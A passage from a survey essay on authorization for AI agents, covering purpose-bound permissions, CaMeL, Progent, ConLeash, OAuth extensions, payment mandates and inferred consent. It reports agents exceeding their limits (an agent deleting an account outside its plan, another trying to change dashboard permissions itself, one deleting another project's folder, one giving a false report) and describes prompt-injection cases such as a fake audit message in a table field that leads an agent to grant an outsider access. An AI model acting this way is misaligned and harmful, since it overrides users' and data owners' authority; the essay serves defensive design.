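Sinha and Zaharia, in *Permission isn't purpose*, describe an agent at the data company Databricks that can read tables, post summaries to a dashboard and give people access to tables. A user asked it to check the quality of a customer table and post a summary. One field in the table contained a planted note, disguised as a system message about an audit, with instructions to give an outside address access to the table. The agent followed them. Its login permitted the action, so an identity check would not have blocked it.

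Sinha and Zaharia then attached a declared purpose to the session and ran the same attack again. Under their rule, an action passes only if the credentials and the purpose both allow it:

allowed(a) = credentials(a) ∧ purpose(a)

This time the system let the agent read the table, asked a person to confirm the dashboard post and refused to give the outsider access. The user still got the summary. This is one demonstration of the company's own product against an attack the company chose, so it illustrates the rule but gives little evidence of how often the rule works.

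Even a badly worded purpose can't give the agent more than its credentials allow. This is the logic of both the rule and the *Bounded Agents* proposition, and it does not depend on the demonstration. *DelegateGuard* (2026) makes purpose one of several conditions, alongside who holds the permission, which operation it covers, which data may move and where. It denies any action that fails one of these conditions.

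The rule leaves open who declares the purpose. If the planner could set it alone, an injected instruction might lead it to declare a very broad one. Sinha and Zaharia let the agent draft the purpose but require a person to approve it, while *Bounded Agents* takes it from whoever starts the session and never from the model.

In Microsoft's *Tutorial 48*, a guide to its toolkit for controlling agents, the agent declares its own plan, which a person or a system then approves. Software compares each action with the plan, but by default it only monitors the agent and lets unplanned actions proceed. In the tutorial's example, an agent planned to read a balance and transfer funds, then deleted an account instead. The toolkit allowed the deletion, recorded it and lowered the agent's trust score by 50 points. Two stricter settings refuse unplanned actions.

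A purpose also doesn't limit what the agent sends through the actions it permits. The planted note could have told the Databricks agent to put customer details in the dashboard summary, which the user had asked it to post. Silverlock addresses this by narrowing permissions further during a task. In his example, an agent compares a report from a payment processor with the company's ledgers and posts a summary to an internal channel. Before giving the agent the ledgers it asks for, the system closes the agent's routes to the processor and to outside support for the rest of the task, so the agent can't send the ledger data through them. Silverlock admits that such coarse rules will also block harmless work.

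### When a model writes the limits

Writing a purpose by hand for every request would take a long time, so Zhu and Wang tested whether a model could do it. In *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, a server turns the user's message into a short-lived certificate that lists the kinds of action, the records and the amounts the request justifies. Only the authenticated message can grant permissions, not text in an attachment or a web page. The server then hides the tools the request does not need and checks the details of every call. For example, a request to create an entry for 23.50 does not cover a call that enters 2350.

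Both steps are useful, but the second prevents more harm. In a small scripted test with seven hostile or ambiguous tasks, hiding tools still let two unsafe actions through, because a tool that the user legitimately needs can be called with an oversized amount. Checking the details stopped all seven. An instruction in the prompt stopped none, but the test used a planner scripted to act adversarially, which made that result likely.

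In their main experiment, Zhu and Wang had three open-weight models, which anyone can download, write the certificates and plan the actions in 306 trials on synthetic tasks. No unsafe action took effect in the 198 trials with an attack or an ambiguous request, but the server accepted 40 unsafe drafts (stored proposals that await a person's review). In 24 of those cases, the certificate had lost or weakened the limit on the amount or the record. The other 16 involved manipulated tool descriptions and drafts that disguised an attempt to delete as a permitted "create" request.

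A separate test helps explain the lost limits. The models identified the right kind of action in 73 to 85 percent of cases but identified the right records in only 18 to 58 percent. Such a model could recognise that Ruth wants a flight and still leave out her €250 limit. Larger or newer models may do better, as the experiment did not include the strongest ones available in 2026.

The figure of zero unsafe effects is weak evidence of safety, because none of the 108 trials with a harmless request ended in a directly completed task either. Thirty-six of those trials produced a draft for review, and 67 failed because the planner's call was malformed. A system that finishes none of its ordinary work has little opportunity to finish anything harmful. Zhu and Wang also did not run the same models without certificates, so the experiment can't show how much safety the certificates added. In a scripted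 comparison, the underlying system prevented every unsafe effect without them.

According to a re-scoring of the recorded trials, stricter checks on amounts and records would have removed all 40 unsafe drafts but also cut the useful drafts from 36 to 15. Zhu and Wang designed these checks after seeing the failures. The narrowing rule guarantees that a certificate can't exceed the existing permissions, but the certificate may still be broader than the user's request.

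### Keeping strangers' text out of the plan

In the designs described so far, the planner may read hostile text, and the gate has to catch any harmful actions that result. CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) also separates the plan from the text the agent reads. *CaMeLoT* (2026), an extension, describes how CaMeL divides the work between two models and an ordinary program called an interpreter.

Suppose Ruth asks her agent to send her hotel confirmation to the address in Tom's latest email. The first model receives only her request and writes a short program that finds the email, extracts the address and sends the confirmation to it. The second model reads the email and returns the address, but it has no tools and can't give the first model instructions. The interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls. If the email contains a hidden command to delete Ruth's calendar, the command can't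 add a step to the program.

The hidden text could still cause the second model to return an attacker's address, and the planned step would then send the confirmation to the attacker. CaMeL therefore labels every value with its source and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy, which could forbid sending the confirmation to an address from an untrusted source. But Ruth's request depends on an address from an email, so someone has to decide which senders the policy should trust.

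*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a standard set of prompt-injection tests, while the agent completed about as many tasks as before. CaMeL's plans are written in a restricted form of Python, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that some features of that language make it hard to prove where a plan's data will go before the plan runs.

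CaMeL protects the plan from attackers, but nobody attacked Yue's agent. CaMeL also relies on the first model to understand the user. If that model misreads a request to suggest deletions as a request to delete, its program will contain the deletions, and the interpreter will carry them out unless a policy forbids it. An agent that uses CaMeL therefore still needs a permission check.

### Fixing the action before deciding on it

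A gate also has to identify the exact action being proposed, and a model can express the same action in many ways. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) therefore rewrites each proposal into a standard, or *canonical*, form before the gate decides. In the paper's example, three versions of an email request differ in field order, a stray space and an empty extra field. The software converts all three into the same record and computes a short fingerprint from it.

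The gate decides from that record, the current policy and the state of the system, so the same three inputs always give the same decision. If it approves the action, it issues a signed pass tied to the fingerprint, and the component that carries out actions is supposed to accept nothing else. If the policy is missing or the gate fails, the action does not go ahead. Fatmi deliberately does not address whether the action is what the user wanted.

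He tested a prototype on a single computer. Half the decisions took at most 2.24 milliseconds and 95 percent at most 9.61, which is negligible next to the time a language model needs. In 200 simulated failures and shutdowns, the gate refused or postponed the action every time. All 10,000 attempts to call a tool directly failed.

Another of Fatmi's figures is hard to reconcile with that last result. He defines coverage as one minus the share of attempted actions that ran without a valid pass, and reports 0.9993 for normal operation, which means about seven in every 10,000 attempts ran without one. He attributes the gap to faults and malformed requests introduced on purpose during the test, but a gate that nothing can bypass should have stopped those too.

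Rewriting is also risky if it removes a difference that matters. A stray space is harmless in an email, but in a file name it may point to another file, so the gate could approve one action while the server performs another. Silverlock's design avoids this mismatch by executing the same fixed representation that it authorised.

The UT Austin slides describe a simpler sequence that developers can build into any program: prepare, approve, recheck, record. In one example, an agent prepares a make-up quiz for a single student, with exact opening and closing times, on the condition that the quiz is unpublished and nobody has attempted it. A person approves that exact proposal, which is much narrower than an instruction such as "fix grades and notify everyone". Just before publishing, the program checks whether the proposal or the conditions have changed. If they have, it stops and prepares a new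 proposal. Afterwards it records what happened on the course website, since the agent's account is not evidence. The false report from Lemkin's agent shows why an independent record is useful.

This sequence needs no second model and leaves little room for interpretation, but a person must approve every consequential effect. In Haryanto's loop, one mandate can cover thousands of actions, which saves the person time but makes the loop depend much more on how well someone wrote the mandate.

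### What the gate depends on

Anderson's reference monitor had to check every attempt at access, a requirement that is harder to meet for an agent. Silverlock notes that checking every tool call achieves little if the agent can open its own connection to the internet. He therefore adds a second check in the network, although it can often detect only where data is going, not what it contains. The UT Austin slides describe another gap: a program that contacts a university's course system directly makes no tool call, so the harness never prompts anyone for permission. Tools that run code are especially hard to check. The OpenAI agent on the Sepolia network wrote its own program to search for wallets, and a gate that received only the request "run this program" would have had little basis for allowing or refusing it.

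The mandate can also be bad. Haryanto imagines one that requires a runway of at least 45 minutes. A planner could then propose hiring fifty engineers at $200,000 each for a company with $10,000 in cash, and the fixed rules would allow it. He acknowledges the objection that his loop only replaces the problem of training a model well with that of writing mandates well. He replies that accountable people should set policy openly. That is a good answer about who is responsible, but it does not make mandates easier to write. Matt Robb in effect wrote a mandate when he chose "always allow", and he misjudged what it covered.

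Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, add that an action can be authorised under a policy that is itself unjust or incomplete. They also show that a mandate may need rules about combinations of actions. For example, a company might let an employee draft and approve payments, but not approve a payment they drafted.

The second model in Haryanto's gate, the judge, can also make mistakes. Haryanto cites research that found language models unreliable as judges of safety. The judge also reads reasons that the planner wrote, and a capable planner could write them to persuade. The judge's errors are hard to count because, as Bhatia and Neuman point out, nobody can observe what the user really wanted. When the judge misses a violation, only the fixed rules still limit the action. Any limit whose violation the principal could not tolerate therefore belongs in those rules, and the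 judge should handle only cases where an occasional miss is acceptable.

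## What a recorded permission has to contain

A gate can enforce only the terms recorded in a grant. If the record contains only "Ruth approved the trip", no fixed rule can use it to allow a €240 seat but block a €4,000 one. A small office request shows how much detail the record needs.

### From a request to a grant

In *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* (Biometric Update, 2026), Vivek Vuppala, who builds AI products for companies, describes a hypothetical employee, Emily, who has a review with a customer, Acme, the next day. She asks her company's assistant to get her viewing access to the usage dashboard for Acme. Her sign-in shows who she is, and she has said what she wants, but neither settles what the agent may do for her.

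The workflow first replaces Emily's words with identifiers. It takes her identity from the signed-in session and uses a stored link to find her account in the analytics program. The agent looks for the dashboard in a catalogue that lists only what Emily is allowed to know about, and if two dashboards match, it asks her to choose. The workflow then uses the dashboard's internal identifier, which stays the same if somebody renames it. A policy check confirms that Emily works on the Acme account and may request viewing access. The agent shows her exactly what it will submit, and her confirmation results in a short grant.

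| Field | What the grant records | What it does not cover |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Emily's account in the analytics program | A request for a colleague's account |
| Which agent | The company's assistant | The same request from another program |
| Which object | The Acme usage dashboard | Any other dashboard |
| Which operation | Submitting a request for viewing access | A request for editing access |
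| Expiry | A time when the unused permission lapses | A request after that time |
| Number of uses | One | A second, separate request |

The request system compares each submission with this record and accepts only one that matches. A different dashboard or access level needs a new confirmation from Emily. The connection may fail after the system has saved the request but before the agent receives a reply. If the agent then sends the identical request again, the system returns the original tracking number instead of creating a new request.

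The permitted operation is narrower than Emily's wish. She can't open the dashboard yet, so she can't grant the agent access to view it. She can only let the agent request access on her behalf. Granting that access requires a second permission from someone with authority over the dashboard. In the example, Emily adds that the owner is out and tells the agent to just give her access. The agent tries to change the dashboard's permissions directly, but the analytics program rejects the change because the agent's connection can only check access. A separate service holds the credential for changing it. Vuppala based this on a real test in which a tester mentioned an absent owner and a deadline. The agent's designers intended it to file a request, but it almost immediately tried to change the permissions itself.

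The record must also show that a person agreed. If the agent can press its own approve button, a stored approval doesn't prove that. Vuppala accepts a signed-in session for routine requests, but for riskier ones he wants something the agent can't produce, such as a biometric check. He also wants the record to include what Emily saw, and her approval to cover only that. If the screen offered viewing access and the record lists editing, she agreed only to viewing.

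Emily's grant has no field for its purpose. If the customer cancels the review, the request still matches every field, so the agent is still allowed to submit it. The expiry limits the harm here, but a grant that lasts for months would need to include a purpose or a condition tied to one.

### What OAuth can express

Most of these fields already have a standard format. OAuth 2.0 is the standard that lets a program use a person's account at another service without receiving the password. An *authorization server* prompts the person for approval, then issues an *access token*, a credential the program presents with each call. The token carries one or more *scopes*, which are usually fixed labels such as "read calendar".

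Scopes are coarse labels. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell write in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* that scopes are sufficient for a request to read someone's profile, but not for a request to transfer 45 euros to a particular merchant. A scope called "request dashboard access" would let Emily's assistant request access to any dashboard, at any level, until the token expired.

Their extension, RFC 9396, replaces the label with a structured entry. Each entry must state its type, and it can also list actions, locations, kinds of data and the identifier of a single object. A service can add fields of its own. Emily's permission might look like this, with the last two fields defined by her company:

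```
{
  "type": "access_request",
  "actions": ["submit"],
  "identifier": "dashboard-4471",
  "access_level": "view",
  "for_account": "emily-0932"
}
```

The token can carry the expiry. The extension's common fields do not include one for the number of uses, so the company would have to add that too.

In this format, an entry that lists "read" and "write" as actions and "contacts" and "photos" as data allows all four combinations. A permission to read contacts and write photos, and nothing else, therefore needs two entries. The server must refuse an entry containing a field it does not recognise. If it ignored a field that held a spending limit, for example, it would grant more than the person had approved.

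Lodderstedt and colleagues do not offer a standard way to decide whether one entry covers another. Permission to write may include permission to read in one service but not in another. A gate therefore needs the service's own rules, as well as the entry, to determine whether a grant covers an action. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026), which is still a draft, proposes a way for programs to look up what each type of entry means and a standard reply for when an entry lacks necessary details.

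*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues), a second extension, covers the first two rows of Emily's grant, the person and the agent. It distinguishes impersonation from delegation. With impersonation, the agent receives a token that makes it look like Emily to the service. With delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and the token can name both of them. If Emily were an administrator, an impersonating agent could have changed the dashboard's permissions, and the log would have shown her name. Under delegation, a program that receives both names can refuse the agent something it would allow Emily to do herself.

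But Jones and colleagues let the authorization server decide whether to issue a token with both names. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, finds that existing standards do not represent the acting agent consistently. The draft proposes three separate fields for the registered application, the principal who authorises the action and the agent that carries it out. Even a complete token would not settle what Emily may delegate. Vuppala points out that the organisation has to decide that, and that the system receiving the token has to enforce it.

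### What a payment mandate binds

Shoppers often have to give permission before anyone knows what the final basket will contain. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) handles this with signed records called mandates, which come in two stages. An *open* mandate records the user's limits and goals before a basket exists. A *closed* mandate authorises one finished checkout. Each stage has a checkout mandate for the merchant and a payment mandate for the companies that process the payment.

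Ruth's open payment mandate might set a budget of €250 and name her card. Once the agent has found a seat for €240, AP2's *Payment Mandate* requires the closed mandate to include the payee, the amount, the currency and a fingerprint computed from the checkout. The merchant signs that checkout, according to AP2's *Checkout Mandate*. If the airline later added a suitcase to the order, the order would no longer match the fingerprint.

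However, AP2 allows a closed mandate to record the agent's authorisation instead of the user's, so Ruth may never see the final basket. In that case, her consent rests entirely on the open mandates. If those contained only a budget, a €240 ticket for the wrong week would satisfy them.

Verifiable Intent, a specification that Mastercard and Google developed together, addresses the related problem of proving where an agent's permission came from. Mastercard's March 2026 announcement, *Verifiable Intent*, says that anyone can use the specification. The project's description, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, sets out a chain of signed credentials from the provider of the payment credential to the user and from the user to the agent. Each link fixes which key may sign the next, and each party sees only the parts it needs. A merchant can therefore check that the agent's limits came from Ruth without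 reading everything she signed.

Only some of a user's instructions become enforceable limits. According to Bhatia and Neuman, who think "verified" is too strong a word, the standard enforces limits on the amount, the merchant and the time window, but includes open-ended instructions without enforcing them. Suppose Ruth asks for a quiet hotel at no more than €130 a night. Software can refuse a payment of €150, but it has no basis for refusing €120 to a hotel above a nightclub, because "quiet" is only text attached to the mandate.

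The text can still serve as evidence if Ruth disputes the booking. It may also help beforehand. The Paypers' *Mastercard introduces Verifiable Intent co-developed with Google* reports that merchants in autonomous purchases can see enough to judge whether to ask for further confirmation. The merchant has its own interest in that decision, because asking may lose the sale and not asking may mean having to refund a disputed payment.

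### Giving "always allow" a boundary

Emily's grant covers one request, and a closed mandate covers one checkout. Neither helps someone whose agent reads dozens of files an hour, who will soon look for an "always allow" button. That button usually applies to a whole tool. If the person clicks it when the agent wants to search a sales folder for prices, they also allow the agent to search every other folder on the computer.

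Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, built ConLeash to give that button a boundary. It sits between the agent and tools that connect through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for offering tools to agents. It describes each tool call by four properties:

φ = ⟨source, destination, sensitivity, effects⟩

The source is where the data comes from, and the destination is where it goes. Sensitivity is whether the data is private, and the effects include reading, writing, deleting and running code. ConLeash orders the values of each property from narrow to broad. For example, one exact file is narrower than its folder, which is narrower than the whole computer, and permission to read is narrower than permission to read and write. A new call φ falls within an earlier permission φ′, written φ ⊑ φ′, only if all four of its properties do.

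When the agent searches the sales folder for the first time, ConLeash lets the user choose how broad a permission to give, such as this file or this folder. If she picks the folder, the agent can search there again without asking. A search of her home directory triggers a new prompt because the source is broader. So does reading a file of passwords in the sales folder, because the data is more sensitive. Since the four properties can't always distinguish one folder from another, a permission can also include a path.

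ConLeash reuses earlier consent when an existing permission covers the call. If several rules cover it, ConLeash applies the narrowest ones. If those conflict, or if no rule applies, it asks the user. The user can also set prohibitions that no permission overrides, such as never sending files from outside the project to external recipients. The sensitivity label stays with the data, so compressing a private file before emailing it does not avoid the prohibition.

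Li and colleagues also describe merging rules automatically. If a user has always allowed reading two files in a folder, the system could replace both permissions with one for the whole folder. That would reduce the number of prompts, but it would also allow reading files the user never approved. The working version of ConLeash offers the broader options and lets the user choose.

Sixteen people tried ConLeash and an ordinary interface with the choices allow, deny and always allow. They chose a lasting permission in 46.3 percent of their decisions with ConLeash, compared with 13.3 percent with the ordinary interface, and every lasting permission under ConLeash had a boundary. Fifteen preferred ConLeash and one had no preference. ConLeash let 41.9 percent of tool calls through without a prompt by reusing earlier consent. Li and colleagues don't report the same figure for the ordinary interface,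 where "always allow" also lets later calls through, so the 41.9 percent does not measure how many fewer prompts people saw with ConLeash.

The study was small, and the comparison used recorded tool calls while a researcher watched by video. Thirteen participants had said beforehand that they use "always allow" just to make prompts stop, so the 13.3 percent may be low partly because people take more care when someone is watching. The results show that people will choose a bounded permission when the interface offers one. They are weaker evidence of whether those people would refuse later calls that go too far.

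A second test used 50 real work sessions from six developers. By ConLeash's definition, 291 of the 1,435 tool calls, about one in five, went beyond what the user had authorised. ConLeash detected 278 of them. An "always allow" permission for the whole tool detected none, because it allows every later call to that tool. In one session, an agent working on one project deleted a folder belonging to another.

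ConLeash uses a language model to label each call by the four properties, so a wrong label can lead to a wrong decision even though fixed rules handle the remaining steps. The labeling is also slow, taking 4.69 seconds per call, compared with 8.2 milliseconds for the rules. ConLeash can't put a time limit on a permission, such as "allow for today".

Matt Robb's keyboard sale shows another limit. If he had marked his home address as sensitive, ConLeash could have asked him before Muse sent it. But answering a buyer's question and accepting the buyer's offer would probably have had the same source, destination, sensitivity and effect, so permission for one would have covered the other.

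### Rules for a single task

Progent (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) checks the exact details of each tool call. A rule names a tool and sets conditions on its inputs. For example, a rule might let the agent send a Slack message only if the recipient is Alice. Prohibitions take priority over permissions, and Progent blocks any call that matches no rule. An organisation can add fixed rules that the rules for a particular task can't override.

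A language model writes the first set of rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. Suppose Alice asks her agent to carry out the to-do list in an email. At first the agent may only search for that email. The list turns out to ask for a summary of recent messages on Slack, so the model proposes three more tools. Let A(P) be the set of all calls that the rules P allow. Progent applies new rules P′ automatically only if

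A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

A solver, a program that answers such logical questions exactly, checks this condition. The three tools fail the check, so they need approval. Once the agent has learned Alice's Slack name, the model proposes allowing messages only to her, which passes. If one of the emails then contains a planted command to forward the inbox to a stranger, a model that tries to obey it can only propose wider rules, which again need approval.

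On AgentDojo, a set of prompt-injection tests also used for CaMeL, Progent cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9 percent to 1.0 percent while the agent remained about as useful. Only 6 percent of the proposed rule changes needed approval. The 1.0 percent figure comes from a setting that approved every change automatically, so it does not include the effect of careful human review. When a person reviewed the initial rules and every change that loosened them, no attack succeeded.

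*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticised an earlier version of Progent because a hostile tool result could loosen the rules during an update, and because people make mistakes when they write rules by hand. The solver largely fixes the first problem by guaranteeing that later rules stay within the first set unless someone approves wider ones, provided that person actually reviews them. The second problem remains because the model that now writes the rules can also make mistakes. The solver can't show that the first set matches what the user permitted, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that an ambiguous task may produce rules that are too broad.

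The two systems suit different kinds of permission. Progent's rules can be as exact as Emily's grant, but they apply to one task, and in most of the tested settings nobody reviewed the first set of rules. ConLeash's permissions are less exact, but the user chose each one and can rely on it across many calls.

### When the words do not fit the rules

Translating a sentence into rules can lose part of its meaning. Some limits can't be expressed in the rule language. For instance, ConLeash can't enforce "never add external attendees to calendar events" because it can't distinguish a company's addresses from others. Other sentences are too vague to translate. Participants in the ConLeash study wrote 48 prohibitions, and three failed for this reason, including "don't touch my photos". "Photos" could mean one folder or every image on the computer, and "touch" could mean delete or just open.

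A valid rule can still be wrong. To catch such errors, ConLeash has a model write the rule and separately requests test cases, such as an action the rule should block. It rejects any rule that fails them. But the rule and the test cases are based on the same sentence, so they can share a misreading. In a larger test on mostly synthetic tasks, ConLeash missed 15 of 356 steps that broke a prohibition. Li and colleagues attribute the misses to distinctions that the rule language can't express.

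A faulty prohibition can do more harm than they argue. They conclude that it can at worst cause an unnecessary question, because it never adds permission. But if a user has already allowed changes throughout her home folder and the system then fails to turn "don't touch my photos" into a rule, the earlier permission still covers the photos.

When a request has several reasonable readings R₁, …, Rₙ, a cautious system would act without asking only on what all of them allow:

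A(R₁) ∩ … ∩ A(Rₙ).

Ruth's message about Lisbon allows a search whether she meant to buy or only to look, so the agent can search but has to ask before it buys. If two dashboards match Emily's request, no submission fits both readings, so the agent must ask at once. Under the same rule, the agent should read prohibitions broadly. If one reading of "don't touch my photos" forbids deleting them and another also forbids opening them, the agent should do neither until the user explains.

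A permission request should offer the person concrete choices, and the grant should record what they chose. Rich Authorization Requests already allow this. A program can ask to read a medical record without knowing its number. The person selects the record while approving the request, and the server adds the record's number to the grant.

Some of a user's words will never become rules, and the system should tell her which ones before she relies on them. If Ruth knows that the gate will enforce €130 a night but not "quiet", she can look at the hotel herself before the agent books it. The system should also keep her original sentence beside the rules so that someone can compare the two, although the sentence itself does not grant any permission.

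All of this depends on noticing the ambiguity. Usually a model has to do that, and if it finds only one reading of a request, it has no reason to ask. Showing the person the exact action before she confirms it, as Emily's assistant does, gives her a chance to catch the reading the model missed.

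## Whether permission may be inferred from what a user wants

Emily needed only a few seconds to read and confirm one exact request. But an agent booking a trip may need a name, a date of birth, a calendar and card details within a minute, and if it asked about each one, the user would do much of the work herself. Some researchers therefore want software to predict what she would answer and act on the prediction. If that is legitimate, a good enough guess about what a user wants can replace her permission.

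### The case for predicting the answer

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* that the two ways phone apps request permission do not suit agents. An app can ask at installation because its developer knows what data it will need, but an agent often finds that out during the task. An app can also ask when it needs the data, which is tolerable for a few things such as location. An agent may need many items for one request, however, and people tire of constant prompts. Wu and colleagues propose an assistant that learns from a person's past permission decisions and makes later ones for them. Their paper covers only data access, not actions such as purchases.

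Inferring permission could work only if people's choices follow patterns. To test this, the researchers recruited 205 adults in the United States and excluded two for invalid responses. Each participant imagined training a personal assistant and decided what it could share in 20 scenarios, drawn from a pool of 65 across eight domains. For each item of data, they could choose "always share", "never share", or a yes or no for that occasion only. Five of the 20 scenarios included data that the task did not need, and the researchers warned participants to watch for this.

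| Domain | Always share | Never share | Ask again next time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | 55.6% | 2.9% | 41.5% |
| Health and fitness | 48.9% | 7.7% | 43.4% |
| Smart home | 41.6% | 9.3% | 49.1% |
| Travel | 36.0% | 10.5% | 53.5% |
| Shopping | 32.2% | 12.0% | 55.8% |
| Work and productivity | 30.8% | 8.6% | 60.6% |
| Social | 30.4% | 8.1% | 61.5% |
| Finance | 22.2% | 16.9% | 60.9% |
| All | 33.8% | 10.7% | 55.5% |

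Choices also varied within a domain. For travel, participants chose "always share" in 43.9 percent of decisions about the calendar but only 17.8 percent of those about cloud storage, which held passport scans and visa records. Still, most individuals were fairly consistent within a domain. Among pairs of participants who had answered the same requests, about 70 percent had similar preferences for at least 60 percent of the data types.

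Participants were more guarded when the agent asked for unneeded data. The share who chose "always share" at least once fell from 82.8 to 74.4 percent, and the share who chose "never share" at least once rose from 68.0 to 78.8 percent. Only a quarter of the scenarios contained unneeded data, so people had fewer chances to give either answer in those scenarios, which may explain part of the fall but can't explain the rise.

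Whether people shared an unnecessary item depended a lot on whether they recognised it as unnecessary. They refused 62.5 percent of the time when they did, but shared the item in about 78 percent of cases when they wrongly thought the task needed it.

### What 85 percent accuracy measures

The predictor has two parts. A language model receives the person's age range, education, attitudes to AI and privacy, and past decisions. A second program uses *collaborative filtering*, a technique common in film recommendations, to predict the person's choices from those of people with similar records. The language model receives this program's most confident predictions as extra examples.

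The combined system correctly predicted 85.1 percent of 7,563 decisions by 181 people. It would have shared 15.2 percent of the items that people had refused to share (roughly 350) and withheld 14.8 percent of those they had allowed (roughly 780).

Because people allowed sharing more than twice as often as they refused it, a program that always shared would have been right 69 percent of the time. Without any record of a person's past decisions, the predictor was right 66.9 percent of the time. Adding the person's decisions from one to four scenarios raised its accuracy to 77.7 percent. When the system acted only on its most confident predictions, its accuracy was 94.4 percent, but it covered only 25.9 percent of decisions and left the rest to the user. Wu and colleagues favour dividing decisions between the system and the user in this way, and present the system as a proof of concept.

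A bigger problem is that the test counted only "always" and "never" as correct answers, leaving out the "ask me next time" answers that made up more than half of the total. The 85.1 percent figure therefore applies to decisions that people were willing to make permanently. The test doesn't show what the predictor would do with someone who agrees to share her passport today but wants to decide again tomorrow.

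In *Structure-Aware Transformers for Hierarchical Authorization in Personal AI Agents*, Cui, Ding and Bi (2026) reused the data with a better definition of permission. They counted only "always share" as permission for automatic sharing and grouped the other three answers together. Their model used only background details to predict the choices of people who were not in its training data. It scored about 0.68 on a measure of how often a model ranks a granted permission above one that was not granted, where 0.5 is chance. The two results are not directly comparable, because this model had none of those people's past decisions to learn from, but the score is far too low to justify acting for a stranger.

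Human agents also infer what their principals want, but American agency law requires their belief about this to rest on what the principal has made known to them. A user's own past answers might meet that condition in similar cases, but the choices of strangers who resemble her do not, even if they help predict what she wants.

An agent needs a user's agreement even if it can predict perfectly that she would give it. A shop that knew for certain which customers would buy a coat still could not charge their cards before they agreed to buy it. Asking also lets the user add a condition or change her mind. If a user replies, "Yes, book that flight, up to €250", a system that had correctly predicted "yes" would have missed the limit.

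### Wishes have no later check

Bhatia and Neuman doubt that anyone could establish how accurate guesses about what a user wants are, because a system can confirm afterwards that a payment stayed within Ruth's budget but not that she wanted the hotel. Her feedback is a poor substitute because it is affected by how the trip turned out. If a flight she had wanted was delayed, she might complain about it, and if the weather was good, she might accept a hotel she would have refused beforehand.

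It is hard to set a confidence threshold for inferring permission. Suppose an agent acts whenever it estimates at least a 90 percent chance that the user wants the action. To check the estimates, its developer would have to count how often such actions matched what users wanted, but no such count exists. Developers can count complaints and accepted results, but these show only what users will tolerate. Bhatia and Neuman call this problem the *calibration paradox*.

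The developer could partly get around this problem by picking cases at random, asking the user instead of acting, and comparing her answer with the prediction. This would measure how well the system predicts answers, which is arguably the better target, since consent is an answer and not a hidden wish. But users may answer based on wrong information. Participants in the permission study readily shared unneeded data that they believed the task required, so a system could predict their answers perfectly and still disclose too much.

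Bhatia and Neuman propose reporting the estimate separately from the rule check, so that a high estimate can't make up for a failed rule. If Ruth's limit is €250, a fare of €268 fails even if the agent is 97 percent sure she would pay it. Separate reporting also prevents a payment that passed the rules from being presented as one she wanted. For this reason, Bhatia and Neuman object to the name "Verifiable Intent", although they consider the standard's cryptography sound.

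They ask why anyone should report an estimate that nobody can validate, and answer that it at least shows the user the uncertainty. They are right about the word "verified", but a precise number can mislead too. "92 percent likely to match your wishes" suggests that the figure comes from counting actual cases. Ruth may learn more from a plain statement such as "You did not say whether the ticket must be refundable."

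### Tying the threshold to what can be undone

Bhatia and Neuman also want the required confidence to depend mainly on whether an action can be reversed. They do not give a formula, but a simple comparison of costs shows why reversibility matters. Let q be the probability that the user wants the action, L the loss if she does not, and c the cost of interrupting her to ask. Acting without asking is worthwhile only if (1 − q)L < c, or

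q > 1 − c/L.

Suppose Ruth values the attention needed to answer a question at ten cents. Under the formula, the agent needs 80 percent confidence to add a calendar entry without asking if a mistake would take fifty cents' worth of effort to correct. To buy a non-refundable €240 ticket, it needs 99.96 percent. Given the calibration problem, nobody could show that an agent's estimates are that reliable, so the agent should ask before it buys. The formula only weighs the burden of asking against the loss from a mistake, so the agent still needs permission even when a guess is worth making.

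If the threshold for inferring permission is very high everywhere, the agent asks so often that people approve without reading. But if a system can easily and quietly undo its mistakes, developers may let agents guess more often, since the developers benefit from the smoother experience while others bear much of the harm. Bhatia and Neuman propose counting every reversal against the agent that caused it, as aviation programmes record near misses. They acknowledge that nobody has yet measured whether developers of such systems do let agents guess more often.

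Sharing data is riskier than it looks because it is hard to undo. Unlike a pending charge, which a system can cancel, a passport number can't be taken back once someone has received it. The roughly 350 unwanted disclosures in the prediction test would therefore be among the actions that need the most confidence, at least when the data is sensitive.

### When a wish should not become permission

An agent may understand a user's wish perfectly and still have to refuse it. *How Agents Ask for Permission* gives the example of a customer-service agent, which serves many people with conflicting goals. If each customer's intent decided what the agent was permitted to do, any customer could use it against the others. The survey cites a report by the journalist Brian Krebs that hackers used Meta's AI support bot to seize Instagram accounts. The hackers' intent was clear, and understanding it more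 accurately would not have given them a right to the accounts.

*τ²-Bench* (2025), a set of tests for conversational agents, includes a policy for an online shop under which the agent must first identify the customer by email address, or by name and postcode, and must refuse requests that concern anyone else. If a man asks for the delivery address on his former partner's order, the agent has to refuse, however plausible his reason. The identity check is weak, since a former partner may well know the name and postcode, but the rule correctly makes permission depend on whose order it is rather than on what the user wants.

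Under the rules in *PolicyGuide* (2026), a customer's statement can establish her own choices and preferences, but not the facts on which the shop's policy depends. If she wants to cancel an order and says that it has not shipped, the agent has to look up the shipment. In *Authorization Closure Graph* (2026), a customer who explains why she wants to cancel supplies a fact but does not approve the cancellation. If the policy allows the cancellation, the software displays the exact action, and her confirmation authorizes that action once.

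Such a cancellation needs permission from both the shop and the customer. The shop is the agent's principal, so the example mostly shows that an outsider's wishes can't create permission. Even so, the system has to know whose wishes count before it infers anything from them. A principal's own wishes may not be enough either. *MobileGrail* (2026), which concerns agents that operate phones, describes a user who dictates a sexually harassing message and names the recipient. The user's intent is explicit, but the safety policy still forbids sending the message.

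### Text that changes what the agent infers

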